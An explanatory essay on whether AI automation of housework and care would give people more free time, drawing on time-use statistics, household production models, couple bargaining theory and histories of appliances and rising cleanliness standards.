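# Who gains time when AI automates unpaid domestic and care work

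## What counts as unpaid work, who does it, and how its hours are measured

Unpaid work is housework and care that people do without pay but that a household could in principle pay someone else to do. Housework covers cooking, cleaning, laundry, shopping, repairs and household administration. Care means looking after children and ill, disabled or older people. On a typical day 87 percent of Americans do some of this work, and the average is about 3.7 hours, according to *Unpaid Household Work* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO valued the work at $5.6 trillion or more for 2024, equivalent to about a fifth of gross domestic product, which does not include this work.

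Women do more unpaid work than men, though the gap used to be far wider. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, estimated that between 1900 and 2005, the time American women of prime working age spent on it fell by about 18 hours a week, while men's rose by 13. Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2023) pointed out that research on the future of work had dealt only with paid jobs, even though people in industrialized countries spend comparable amounts of time on unpaid work. AI may now take over some of the chores, but estimates of whose free time would grow depend a good deal on how researchers define and count hours of unpaid work.

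### Reid's test

Economists usually define household production, the making of goods and services at home, as the economist Margaret Reid did in 1934. An unpaid activity counts if it "might be replaced by market goods, or paid services". Ramey still uses Reid's wording. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, applies a version it calls the "third person" test, under which an activity counts if someone would pay an outsider to do it.

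Cooking counts as unpaid work because a restaurant or a hired cook could supply the meal, and bathing a small child counts because a nanny could do it. Watching television doesn't count, since paying someone else to watch a programme gets the payer nothing. Travel is classified by its purpose. The bureau counts the drive to the supermarket, while *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026) excludes commuting because workers can't delegate it.

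Some activities are harder to classify. Gardening yields tomatoes that anyone could buy, but as the National Academies point out, the gardener may be doing it for pleasure. Playing with a child passes the test because babysitters do it, but a parent may not regard a babysitter's hour as a substitute for their own. Passing the test shows only that a household could hand a task over, not that it wants to. Ramey cites a survey from the 1920s in which 55 percent of farm wives named cooking as the work they most enjoyed and 13 percent named child care, with laundry and cleaning at the bottom. People asked in 1985 also ranked cooking above child care, and laundry and cleaning near the bottom. Most people would probably value an hour off laundry more than an hour off cooking.

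### Time diaries and recall questions

Most good figures on unpaid work come from time diaries, which record everything a person did over a day, in order, with start and end times. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), an interviewer telephones one person aged 15 or over in each sampled household and goes through the previous day from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The respondent reports each activity in turn, how long it lasted, and usually where it took place and who else was there. Someone who did two things at once picks the main one. Coders then sort the answers into detailed categories such as laundry or help with homework, and the bureau weights the results so that weekdays and weekends count in proportion. The standard European diary is a paper form that people fill in themselves, in ten-minute slots, with extra space for anything else they did at the same time.

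The cheaper method is a recall question, which asks people roughly how many hours a week they spend on housework. It takes seconds to answer and covers a whole week, while most diaries cover a day or two. *Measuring Time Use* (2002) gives this longer coverage as a reason to include such questions in surveys. But in several studies that Ramey cites, people's estimates for all their activities added up to between 187 and 250 hours a week, more than the 168 hours a week contains. Diary entries have to fit into 24 hours a day, and *Work Hours* (2011) offers this constraint as a possible reason why diarists report less paid work than people who answer recall questions.

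Recall errors distort comparisons when some groups misreport their housework more than others. Kan (2006), in *Measuring Housework Participation*, compared questionnaire and diary answers from the same 632 men and 666 women in a British survey. The mismatch was generally smaller for women. Among women it varied with how irregular their housework hours were and how much housework they did alongside something else, and it was larger for parents of either sex. Men with traditional views of gender roles tended to report more housework in the questionnaire than in the diary, except those who did long hours of it, who reported less. Kan also cites a Danish survey in which both sexes recalled less household work than they had recorded in their diaries, with a larger shortfall among women. A gender gap calculated from recall questions may therefore be too wide or too narrow, and the direction of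 the error can differ between countries.

Diaries did fairly well in one demanding test. Harms, Gershuny and colleagues (2019), in *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study (HETUS)*, asked 148 people in Oxfordshire to keep the European diary for a day while wearing a camera that took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds. For eight of ten broad activities, including unpaid work, the average from the 131 usable diaries was within 10 percent of the camera average. Individual diaries matched the camera records less closely, with significant differences in four of the ten activities. The volunteers were unusually well educated, so ordinary diarists may be less accurate. *Measurement error in stylised and diary data on time use* reports large random errors in both diaries and recall answers, and systematic bias in the recall answers.

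Part of the randomness comes from recording only one day. A person who does all the laundry on Sunday appears in a Monday diary as someone who does none. This evens out in averages over thousands of people, but it makes conclusions about particular households unreliable.

### The gap between women and men

The 168 hours of a week divide into paid work, unpaid work, personal care (including sleep and meals), free time and a smaller amount of study. The figures below show the average week for Americans aged 15 or over, including students and pensioners. They are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' daily averages for 2025 multiplied by seven.

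| Hours a week, United States, 2025 | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 26.7 | 19.9 | −6.9 |
| Housework, including shopping | 15.3 | 22.1 | +6.7 |
| Care work | 3.5 | 5.4 | +1.9 |
| Study | 2.9 | 3.3 | +0.4 |
| Sleep, personal care and meals | 75.8 | 78.3 | +2.5 |
| Leisure and sports | 39.1 | 33.3 | −5.7 |
| Worship, volunteering, calls, other | 4.6 | 5.8 | +1.2 |

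The housework row includes less than an hour a week spent at the doctor's or the hairdresser's, which does not count as work under Reid's test. The survey has no diaries for 30 September to 11 November 2025 because of the federal government shutdown.

Women's unpaid work came to 27.4 hours and men's to 18.8. More than three quarters of the difference was housework, and nearly all of that was cleaning, laundry and kitchen work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population* shows that women averaged 16 minutes a day on laundry, compared with 4 for men, and 27 minutes on indoor cleaning, compared with 12 for men. Men spent more time on the lawn and garden, 16 minutes compared with 8 for women.

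The gap in care looks small mainly because most adults do not live with a young child. In homes with a child under six, women spent 2.8 hours a day on child care as their main activity, and men spent 1.7. GAO found that women and men who care for adults spend similar amounts of time doing so. These figures exclude time spent watching a child while doing something else, which adults living with a child under 13 did for 5.1 hours a day.

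The gap is much larger in India. The *Time Use Survey (TUS)* (2025) from the statistics ministry, MoSPI, gives each activity's share of the day for everyone aged six and over. Those shares work out to about 236 minutes of housework a day for women and girls in 2024 and 24 minutes for men and boys. For care, the figures were about 48 and 13 minutes.

National averages mix people in very different situations, but South Korea has published figures for a narrower group, parents aged 25 to 39 in couples where both have jobs. In 2024, the mothers did two hours of housework and two hours of care a day, according to Kim (2026) in the Korean news report *젊은 아빠 가사·돌봄 10년 새 2배 가까이*. The fathers did 54 minutes of housework and 82 minutes of care. Including paid work, the mothers worked 43 minutes a day more than the fathers, as Jun (2026) also reported in *Fathers take on more, but mothers still bear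 heavier domestic workload*.

### How unequal free time is

An extra hour of unpaid work does not have to mean an hour less of free time, because paid hours also differ. American women did 8.6 more hours of unpaid work a week than men but 6.9 fewer hours of paid work, so their total was 1.7 hours higher. Men still had 5.7 more hours of leisure. Much of the gap that total work doesn't explain comes from women spending more time on sleep and grooming. The leisure gap falls to about 4.5 hours if worship, volunteering, phone calls and uncoded time count as free time.

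The gender gaps in unpaid work and leisure differ most in India. Women there did about four hours a day more unpaid work than men, but the gap in culture, media, leisure and sport was about 20 minutes because men did about three and a half hours more paid work. The two gaps differ less among the Korean dual-earner parents. Mothers did about an hour and three quarters more unpaid work a day than fathers, who did an hour more paid work and had 37 minutes more leisure. A machine that took over much of Indian women's housework could therefore change their paid hours a lot but their free time only a little.

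Time inequality, meaning differences in free time between people or groups, is linked to parenthood and age as well as gender. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *How Australians use their time* (2026), among people who had any free time on the diary day, men averaged 5 hours 48 minutes and women 5 hours 21 minutes, while parents averaged 3 hours 38 minutes and everyone else 6 hours 5 minutes. An average for all women therefore doesn't show how little free time some mothers have. Americans aged 35 to 44 averaged 3.9 hours of leisure a day in 2025, compared with 7.4 hours for those aged 75 and over.

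### Task saving and time gain

Suppose planning the week's dinners and writing the shopping list takes a mother 40 minutes, and a chatbot cuts this to 10. The task saving, the fall in the time needed to do one task to a fixed standard, is 30 minutes. She then picks more ambitious recipes, which add 20 minutes of cooking. Her time gain, the rise in free time after everything has adjusted, is 10 minutes, or zero if she spends those 10 minutes answering work email.

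The chatbot has still been useful in that case, since the family eats better and some work gets done, but she has no more free time than before. A stopwatch can measure the time saved on the task, but measuring the gain in free time requires records of whole days, preferably her partner's as well as her own, because some of the freed time may go to him.

### Software and robots reach different chores

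Chatbots answer questions in text or speech, and agents also carry out steps such as placing an order. Both handle information, while robots handle objects. In the American diaries, information chores take much less time than physical ones. Household management (finances, planning and paperwork) took women 13 minutes a day in 2025 and men 7, while cleaning, laundry and kitchen work took women 103 minutes and men 49. If software did all the household management and nothing else changed, the gap between women and men would narrow by 6 minutes a day, and the 54-minute gap in physical chores would remain.

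Software may affect more than those 13 minutes. Americans averaged 18 minutes a day buying goods and another 16 travelling to buy goods and services. An agent that orders groceries for delivery can save people some of those trips, though a paid driver then makes them. The American survey also records only the main activity, with an exception for minding children, so someone who works out the week's appointments while chopping onions is recorded only as cooking. The survey therefore misses any such secondary work that researchers call cognitive household labour, or the mental load, which consists of anticipating, planning, deciding and monitoring.

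A chatbot can help with some care work, such as homework, but it can't do physical tasks such as bathing a toddler. On an average day in 2025, 2 percent of Americans helped a child in their household with homework, for about 55 minutes each, and about 13 percent gave a child physical care, for about 70 minutes each.

Machines have so far had little part in the official accounts of this work. Bridgman divides household appliances between cooking and housework, and treats child care, adult care and shopping as labour alone. He leaves personal computers out of household production because people also use them for leisure, so a computer does not count as household equipment even when a family uses a chatbot on it to plan meals.

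## Economic theory: why a labour-saving machine may not free any time

When a machine saves someone an hour of housework, that person can rest, do other housework or work an extra hour for pay. Economists study this choice with a model that goes back to *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (Becker, 1965), which treats the household as a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its members' time. A home-cooked dinner takes groceries, a stove and an hour of the cook's time. Its full cost is the price of the goods plus what the cook could have earned in that hour.

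Becker saw that better household technology affects paid hours in two opposing ways. If an hour at home produces more, activities that take a lot of time become more worthwhile relative to others, so people do more of them and work less for pay. But the household is also better off and wants more of everything, including things it has to buy, which is a reason to work more for pay. Becker counted both scrubbing a floor and watching television simply as time outside paid work. *Leisure, Home Production and Work* argues that housework and leisure respond differently to economic change and should be treated separately, as they are in the models below.

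### A model with three uses of time

Ramey set out a simplified version of a model from Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, who wanted to explain why married women took paid jobs in the 20th century. The household values market goods (Cm), home goods (Ch) and leisure (L), with weights that add up to one:

U = μ ln(Cm) + ν ln(Ch) + (1 − μ − ν) ln(L)

It makes home goods from equipment K and hours of unpaid work H:

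Ch = [θK^ρ + (1 − θ)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the weight on equipment. The household rents equipment at price q and earns a wage w. The elasticity of substitution, ε = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how readily equipment replaces human time. It would be high for a machine that washed, dried and folded clothes unattended, but it is low for a better oven, which is of little use without a cook.

The household chooses its mix so that the last dollar of equipment and the last dollar's worth of time add equally to output. This gives Ramey's condition for the ratio of equipment to time:

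K/H = [(θ/(1 − θ)) · (w/q)]^ε

Multiplying by q/w gives x, the spending on equipment for each dollar's worth of home time:

x = (θ/(1 − θ))^ε · (w/q)^(ε − 1)

With log utility the household always devotes fixed shares of its full income to the three things it values. Full income is Becker's term for what the household could have if it put all its time into earning. With total time set to 1 and no other income, that is w, and the share for home goods is νw. Home goods cost wH in time and xwH in equipment, so wH(1 + x) = νw, and therefore:

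H = ν/(1 + x)

Leisure is 1 − μ − ν, and paid work takes the remaining hours.

Suppose a household has 100 hours a week to divide, with μ = ν = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and w = 1, and the rental price of equipment falls from 1 to 0.25.

| | Before | After, ε = 2 | After, ε = 1 | After, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid work (hours) | 15 | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| Paid work (hours) | 45 | 54 | 45 | 40 |
| Leisure (hours) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
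| Equipment (units) | 15 | 96 | 60 | 40 |
| Home goods (units) | 15 | 37.5 | 30 | 26.7 |

When equipment replaces people easily, the household rents a lot of it and cuts unpaid work by nine hours. At an elasticity of 1, unpaid hours don't change. At 0.5, the household does five more hours of unpaid work. It uses more equipment but pays less for it in total, so it needs less money and moves some hours from paid work to the home, where the equipment needs someone to run it. Home output rises by at least 78 percent in all three cases. This is the simplest form of rising standards, in which the household wants more of something because it has become cheaper, without any mistake or social pressure.

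In theory, time spent on housework can rise, fall or stay the same when households acquire labour-saving appliances. Ramey therefore saw no paradox in appliances spreading without a large fall in housework.

### Why leisure stays at 40 hours

Leisure stays constant at 40 hours in the model because of the assumption of log utility. Cheaper equipment makes the household better off, which encourages it to take more leisure, but also makes home goods cheaper relative to leisure, which encourages it to take less. With log utility, these two effects cancel whatever the elasticity of substitution between equipment and time. The model is therefore not evidence that machines leave free time unchanged, because the assumed preferences guarantee that result.

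The result also depends on how readily the household swaps home goods, market goods and leisure for one another. If ε stays at 1 but the household is reluctant to swap them, with an elasticity of 0.5 among the three, the same fall in price raises leisure from 40 to about 44 hours, because a family whose floors are already clean enough takes part of the benefit as rest. If the household swaps them readily, with an elasticity of 2, leisure falls to about 31 hours and unpaid work rises to 23. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to time online, where the effect of ChatGPT on leisure browsing depends on how readily people exchange leisure for productive browsing.

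The household in the table can choose to work 54 paid hours or 40, but many employees can't. If paid work is fixed at 45 hours and everything else is as in the table, leisure has to offset the whole change in unpaid work. Leisure rises to about 46 hours when ε is 2, stays at 40 when ε is 1 and falls to about 36 when ε is 0.5. A machine that replaces people easily should therefore give more free time to someone with fixed hours, or to a pensioner, than to someone who can pick up extra shifts.

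### The "engines of liberation" dispute

Greenwood and colleagues argued that appliances helped move married women from housework into paid jobs. Unlike Ramey's model, their main model assumes that households buy equipment as a complete package or not at all, that people do either 40 hours of paid work a week or none, and that women do all the housework. The new technology cuts weekly housework from 58 hours to 18 but requires eight times as much equipment as the old.

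In the model, falling appliance prices and a narrowing pay gap between women and men together raised the share of married women in paid work by 51 percentage points. Appliances alone accounted for 28 points and the narrower pay gap alone for 10. The other 13 came from the interaction between the two, since higher pay has little effect on a woman who still has 58 hours of housework to do a week.

In the model, leisure rises by about 14 percent, but the gain differs sharply between households. When a woman takes a job, she replaces 40 hours of housework with 40 hours of paid work, so her household has more money and better home goods but no more free time. If she stays out of paid work, the household gains all 40 hours as free time.

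The drop from 58 hours to 18 is an input to this model, so the model isn't evidence that appliances saved that much time. The 58-hour figure also comes from Lebergott, and Ramey found that his estimates rested partly on a table that included the work of servants and other family members.

Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan (2003), whose argument Ramey reports, objected that the result depended on assuming that paid work comes only in fixed blocks and that equipment and time combine in fixed proportions. In versions where ε is 1 and households can swap home-made goods for bought ones, they found that better home technology raises paid hours only if the two kinds of goods are complements. If they are substitutes, paid hours fall, because a family with a better kitchen eats out less and needs less money.

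Becker had described a case of this kind. Shaves made up an important part of barbers' sales in the 1920s, but by the 1950s safety and electric razors had moved nearly all shaving into the home. Although men now shaved themselves, they still saved time because they no longer had to travel to the barber's and wait.

Greenwood and colleagues also tested a version of their model with flexible hours and an adjustable elasticity, and cheaper equipment still accounted for about half of the rise in women's paid work. This version addresses the objections about fixed blocks of hours and fixed proportions, but not the one about home-made and bought goods, because the utility function is still logarithmic. It also offers little support for the idea that appliances create free time. As in Ramey's version, a fall in the price of equipment leaves leisure unchanged, and every hour saved on housework goes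 to paid work.

Estimates of the elasticity differ. Greenwood and colleagues cited estimates of 1.23 and 2.45 and used about 1.5, but warned that both estimates came from short-run business cycles. Ramey compared wages, appliance prices and household equipment over the 20th century and got 0.8, which she called only suggestive because the data had statistical weaknesses. In the worked example, an elasticity of 1.5 would cut unpaid work from 15 hours to about 10, while 0.8 would raise it to about 17. Ramey concluded that the data did not fit the liberation story, since total time in home production hardly changed in the years when appliances spread fastest.

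Neither estimate transfers easily to AI. Most twentieth-century appliances needed someone to load, watch and empty them. A robot that did the loading and emptying could have a much higher elasticity, but a chatbot that plans dinners for someone who still has to cook them may be more like the better oven.

### Who in a couple gets the freed hour

All of these models treat the household as a single decision-maker, so they can't show how a couple divides the time a machine saves. Becker argued that couples divide work efficiently, with the partner who is relatively better at paid work doing more of it and the other doing more at home. On this view, it matters little whose chore the machine takes over, because the couple reassigns the remaining work according to what each can earn. Partners with equal wages and equal skill at home would have no economic reason to give most of the housework to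 the woman.

Bargaining models start from two people who want different things. In the standard version, described in *Bargaining Power in Marriage* (Pollak, 2005), each partner has a fallback, meaning how well off he or she would be if cooperation broke down. The couple settles on the arrangement that maximizes the product of the two partners' gains over their fallbacks, so a partner with a better fallback gets a better deal. In some models the fallback is divorce. In *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market* (Lundberg and Pollak, 1993), it is an uncooperative marriage in which each partner retreats to a traditional role.

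There is good evidence that couples do not act as one person. In the late 1970s Britain changed its child allowance in a way that moved money from husbands to wives. As Pollak recounts, spending on women's and children's clothing then rose relative to spending on men's. A couple with a single set of preferences would have spent the money the same way whichever of them received it. But this evidence concerns spending on clothes, and a couple might bargain more openly over money than over housework.

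Pollak argued that bargaining power depends on a person's wage rate and skill at home production, and that actual earnings are a poor guide to it. A woman who earns nothing while married could take a job after a divorce, so her bargaining power depends on the wage she could earn. Bargaining models therefore predict that a partner whose potential wage rises will get a larger share of any freed time, even if that partner's paid hours don't change.

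The prediction for skill at home is less favourable to whoever does the housework now. A husband who can't cook has a weak fallback if he and his wife can't agree, unless he can buy a good substitute for home cooking, such as a cooking robot. If the fallback is divorce, the robot strengthens his position, and his wife may have to spend part of the time it saves her on other work. If the fallback is an uncooperative marriage in which she would still do the cooking, the robot improves her position too. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

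A partner skilled at care may have less bargaining power to lose than one skilled at housework, because someone can refuse to make a spouse's toast but is unlikely to neglect a child to win an argument. Pollak calls a carer in this position a "prisoner of love", a phrase borrowed from Nancy Folbre.

A different view is that couples act out gender norms, shared ideas of what a wife or husband should do, and that relative wages explain only part of how they divide housework. What happens to a freed hour then depends on whether the norm assigns specific chores or responsibility for the whole home. If laundry is women's work and mowing is men's, a laundry robot frees the wife's time and a robot mower frees the husband's. If the wife is responsible for the whole home, she may spend the freed hour on other chores or on keeping the home to a higher standard, or her husband may drop one of his own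 chores.

The theories differ most clearly for couples in which the woman earns the higher wage. The efficiency and bargaining theories both imply that, other things being equal, the man should do more of the housework. *Identifying Economic Utility and Social Norms in the Allocation of Housework* (Cavapozzi, Francesconi and Nicoletti, 2026) cites several studies that found otherwise. Australian women did more housework than men at every level of relative wages, and one well-known study found that women who were more successful at work than their partners increased their housework.

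Cavapozzi and colleagues then tried to separate people's preferences from the influence of social norms, using a British survey experiment in which 1,245 people rated imaginary households. The experiment randomly varied each partner's share of housework, paid work and hourly pay, along with children and hired help. People were most satisfied with an equal split of housework when both partners did equal paid work, and with more specialization when paid work differed. Women showed no greater liking for housework than men did.

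The researchers combined these ratings with data on real dual-earner couples. The woman did most of the housework in more than 70 percent of these couples, but this was less likely when her peers held more egalitarian views. To reduce the chance that this pattern arose because couples chose like-minded friends, the researchers used variation in whether the peers' mothers had worked for pay. This assumes that the mothers' jobs affected the couples' housework only through the peers' views. The study excluded child care, and satisfaction with an imaginary household may differ from satisfaction with a real one.

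*Marriage and Misallocation* (Lee, 2021) estimates that norms acted on American wives in 1940 like a 44 percent tax on their wages, relative to single women, and that this effect had halved by 2010. A cross-country model by Poschke and co-authors attributes most of the variation in how women and men divide unpaid work to a factor that looks like a stronger dislike of such work among men. These estimates are weaker evidence than the British experiment, because the economists chose the values that made their models fit the data and then interpreted them as norms or dislike.

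Norms seem to explain part of the division of housework that wages do not, but economic incentives matter too. Cavapozzi and colleagues found effects of both, and IZA World of Labor's *The determinants of housework time* lists the gender pay gap as one reason women do more of the work. None of these studies observed couples before and after they got a new machine, so their predictions about what happens to a freed hour are untested.

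### When a machine is worth its price

Income enters Ramey's model through the wage. With ε at 2 and equipment at the lower price, doubling the wage cuts unpaid work from 6 hours to 3.3, because people whose time is expensive rent more equipment. Leisure is still 40 hours, so in this model even the rich gain no free time. The model also lets every household rent equipment in amounts as small as it likes, which real households usually can't do. For a machine that a household must take whole or not at all, a simple break-even rule applies:

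Buy if hours saved per year × value of an hour > yearly cost

A hypothetical robot that costs 6,000 dollars a year, including repairs and lost resale value, and saves five hours a week would save 260 hours a year at about 23 dollars each. It would be worth buying only for a household that values an hour of its time at more than that. The threshold can be much lower for software. A subscription that costs 240 dollars a year and saves half an hour a week would be worth buying for a household that values an hour at more than about 9 dollars.

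The hours in this rule should be those still saved after standards have adjusted, unless the household also values the cleaner floors. The value of an hour is harder to estimate. The wage is the usual starting point, but people who can't choose their paid hours may value an extra free hour at much less. Becker roughly estimated that commuters valued their time at about 40 percent of their hourly earnings, though he wasn't sure whether his assumptions had made the figure too low. At 40 percent, the robot would be worth its cost only to someone earning about 58 dollars an hour or more.

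Whether a couple buys a machine can depend on whose hours it saves. Suppose the woman earns 20 dollars an hour and the man 30, and they value their time at their wages. Five hours a week of her time are worth 5,200 dollars a year, and five of his are worth 7,800. The couple would buy the 6,000-dollar robot to take over his chores but not hers. A pay gap can therefore lead couples to automate men's chores rather than women's, unless they reassign the work or value both partners' time equally.

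A household can pass the break-even test for the robot and still be unable to afford it. A single parent who earns 25 dollars an hour for 30 hours a week passes, but the 6,000-dollar cost is more than 15 percent of her annual earnings before tax. Unless her employer offers more shifts or a bank lends to her, she can't turn the hours the robot saves into money for rent. A household with the same wage rate and some savings could buy the robot at once.

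Falling prices give households another reason to wait. In the model by Greenwood and colleagues, appliance prices fall by about 8 percent a year and households choose when to buy. Rich households buy first and poor ones wait for the price to fall, as poorer American families did with appliances in the 20th century. Until poor households buy, the machine can widen the gap in unpaid work between rich and poor, even if nearly everyone eventually owns one.

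## Historical cases in which standards rose with the machine

Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983) argues that machines made housework less exhausting and far more productive, but that housewives went on doing about as many hours of it as before. When Cowan, a historian, began studying household appliances around 1970, she expected to find that they had freed women to take paid jobs. In an interview with Invention & Technology, *This is the History People Often Care About Most*, she recalled planning to compare yearly figures on women's employment and appliance ownership, but the ownership figures did not exist. She changed her mind after looking at other evidence.

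### Whose work the machines replaced

In Cowan's explanation, a hot meal before industrialization needed a man to chop wood as well as a woman to cook. Shop-bought flour, iron stoves, piped water and factory-made boots replaced work that men and boys had done. Men and boys could then leave home for paid work, while women were tied more strongly "to their cast-iron hearths" (Cowan, quoted in Kirkus Reviews 1983).

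The housewife then lost her helpers. *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (Cowan, 1976) traces this through women's magazines, census figures and surveys of small cities. The women doing housework in magazine illustrations were very often servants before the First World War, but by the end of the 1920s they were housewives. Paid servants had become scarcer and more expensive, and the unmarried daughters and aunts who used to help without pay were finding jobs in town.

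As more families bought cars, grocers, bakers and even doctors stopped coming to the door, and housewives had to drive to them instead. Cowan's 1980s American Heritage article *Less Work For Mother?* cites an estimate that women in the 1970s spent about one full working day a week travelling and shopping, compared with less than two hours a week in the 1920s.

All this work fell to one woman partly because her family didn't have to pay her. A family had to pay a laundress every week but bought a washing machine only once. Under new theories of child rearing, whoever looked after the children also had to keep up with the latest advice on nutrition and infection, and few families could find a nursemaid who did. Cowan suspected that advertisers encouraged the change by selling appliances as replacements for the maid, though she called this only a hypothesis. She doubted that anyone could separate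 cause from effect, since a shortage of servants made families want machines and machines made it easier to do without servants.

In her best-known comparison, which Ramey quotes, the American housewife of 1950 single-handedly produced a middle-class standard of health and cleanliness for her family, while her counterpart of 1850 needed a staff of three or four to do the same. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, added that only a fraction of families could have had such a staff in 1850. So the machines gave most families a standard of living they had never had. The comparison is good evidence that an hour of housework produced much more in 1950 than in 1850, but it doesn't show that anyone worked fewer hours.

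The vacuum cleaner had different effects in richer and poorer homes. In comfortable households, the wife began vacuuming floors that a maid had swept, so her hours rose. A poorer family might move from a small flat to a small house and buy carpets, which the wife vacuumed every week instead of beating them twice a year. Her hours did not fall, but she kept a larger home cleaner than her mother could have.

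Some technologies did remove work for good. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a child with measles could need a month of nursing in bed, and a child with pneumonia could need six months. Cowan counts these medicines among the household technologies that made it easier for mothers to take jobs. Standards had little room to rise because people don't want more nursing when it becomes easier, whereas they do want more clean shirts.

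### Laundry

Washing by hand meant carrying water, heating it, scrubbing, rinsing, wringing and hanging out, followed by ironing with flatirons reheated on the stove. In 1945–46 the federal agency for rural electrification timed this work with 12 farm wives. *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024) reports that a 38-pound load took about 4 hours to wash by hand and another 4.5 hours to iron. With electrical equipment, washing took 41 minutes and ironing an hour and three quarters, saving about six hours, or 71 percent. One of the women, a Mrs Verett, wore a pedometer, which showed that she walked 3,181 feet to do the wash by hand and 332 feet with the electrical equipment.

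These figures are for a complete set of equipment, including a dryer, an electric iron and a water heater. The washers that families bought in the 1920s saved much less time, because the housewife had to stand by to start and stop the machine, add soap and feed the clothes through a wringer. The study also fixed the size of the load, so it could not measure changes in how much a family washed.

Households began washing much more laundry. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt went into the wash. Housewives began changing both sheets every week instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding one clean one. Teenagers changed their underwear daily instead of weekly. When no-iron fabrics arrived in the 1960s, clothes that had gone to the dry cleaner went into the machine at home. Cowan estimated that by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times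 as much, by weight, as her mother had.

Families had previously sent some of this laundry out. In the early 20th century many families, including some very poor ones, paid a laundress, and by the 1920s nearly every city neighbourhood had a steam laundry. Cowan argues that the electric washer put both out of business. Mokyr's figures suggest that laundries had never taken over most of the work, since even well-off American families spent only about 2 dollars a month on laundry in 1919. Many working-class British households used a "bag wash" service that returned the clothes damp, so the housewife still had to dry and iron them.

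Women spent an average of 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964, according to the figures Cowan cites. If the time per load had fallen by 71 percent over those years, as it did for the farm wives, women would have had to wash about 3.7 times as much at home to reach 6.2 hours. This is only a rough illustration, because many women already had some equipment in 1925 and 12 farm wives are a very small sample. But it shows how doing more laundry could cancel out a large saving in time per load.

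AI could bring paid work back into the home in the same way. A family that now pays a tax adviser or a tutor might do the job itself with a chatbot, saving money but spending more of its own time.

### What the histories leave uncertain

These cases explain how hours could stay the same, but they can't show how many hours the average household gained or lost. Cowan's 1976 study looked at middle-class readers of magazines such as the *Ladies' Home Journal*. She thought it likely that standards of cleanliness had risen in the 1920s but said she could not prove it, because people seldom wrote down how often they changed the sheets.

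The early time studies have problems. Ramey points out that none before 1965 used a nationally representative sample, and researchers disagreed about whether an hour at the playground was work or leisure. Cowan emphasized a 1928 study in Oregon in which farm wives did 61 hours of housework a week and town wives 63.4, although town homes were more likely to have electricity. But farm wives also had farm work, which may have limited their housework regardless of their equipment. Mokyr recommends reading the "more" in Cowan's title as "not less".

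### Germs, vitamins and the value of an extra hour

Cowan's account leaves open why families wanted so much more cleanliness. Mokyr's answer is that they had learned what dirt could do. In his model, people value housework partly because they believe it keeps the family healthy. With paid hours fixed, a housewife keeps working until one more hour of housework seems worth as much as one more hour of leisure. In slightly simplified notation:

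b · (∂U/∂H) · (∂H/∂D) + ∂U/∂D = ∂U/∂L

Here U is well-being, H is health, D is hours of housework and L is hours of leisure. The first term is the health benefit she expects from another hour of housework, and the second is how pleasant or unpleasant that hour is. The factor b is 0 if she thinks housework has no effect on health, 1 if she judges the effect correctly and more than 1 if she overestimates it. When b rises, she gives up leisure to do more housework. A machine that makes the work less unpleasant has the same effect, even if it saves no time, because it raises the second term.

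Mokyr describes three changes in knowledge that raised b. From the 1830s, statisticians linked disease to filth. From the 1860s, germ theory explained the link and suggested that households could prevent infection themselves. In the early 20th century, researchers traced diseases such as scurvy and rickets to missing nutrients, so choosing meals also became a matter of health. The resulting advice was addressed almost entirely to women. Schools, visiting nurses and volunteers carried it into working-class homes, and soap companies paid for much more of it.

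Some of the extra work probably saved lives. British infant mortality fell by more than two thirds between 1899 and 1942, and Mokyr considers better household practice a major cause of the long decline in deaths from infection. His article doesn't estimate how much of the decline was due to housework rather than, say, cleaner water or higher incomes.

Some of the cleaning was unnecessary. Experts wrongly blamed household dust for spreading many diseases, and women sterilized pots that needed only washing. As late as 1932, *Good Housekeeping* was explaining how to disinfect picture frames. Mokyr notes that in later surveys women with jobs did 26 hours of housework a week, compared with 55 for full-time housewives, with no known harm to anyone's health. He adds that this doesn't prove women cleaned too much before antibiotics, when an infection could kill a child and extra caution made sense.

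### When higher standards are a loss

A family that uses the time saved on a task to protect a baby from diarrhoea has not wasted it, even though nobody has more free time. Economists would normally treat any such choice as a benefit, since the family could have taken the time as leisure. One exception, in Mokyr's model, is when b is above 1 and the housewife gives up leisure for health benefits that don't exist.

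Mokyr points out that one family member's beliefs can also set the standard while another member does the work. Money made this worse, because a wife could usually decide for herself to spend another hour on the washing but needed her husband's consent to spend cash on a laundry. In such a household the husband and children get clean clothes while the wife loses free time, and a household average would not show this.

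Social pressure is harder to judge. Cowan found that magazines of the 1920s constantly portrayed mothers as guilty or embarrassed, for instance about sending a child to school in scuffed shoes. If mothers polished shoes mainly to avoid standing out, they all worked longer for little gain, because the neighbours' children had shiny shoes too. Cowan later conceded that the guilt in the magazines may reflect new advertising techniques more than any change in how women felt.

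Time figures don't measure the benefit of lighter work. Cowan thought machines had let women hold a job and run a home without ruining their health. Smithsonian Magazine (2022) cites studies that link electrification to fewer deaths among mothers and children.

### Child care since the 1990s

Child care already followed this pattern in the 1920s. Middle-class mothers had fewer children than their own mothers, but they were expected to sterilize bottles, weigh babies daily, consult teachers and drive children to music lessons. A similar rise, recorded in good diary data, began in the 1990s. Garey Ramey and Valerie Ramey (2010) found in *The Rug Rat Race* that American mothers with a college degree increased their child care by more than nine hours a week from the mid-1990s, and other mothers by more than four. The increase is surprising because graduates' wages were also rising, so spending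 an hour at home meant giving up more pay.

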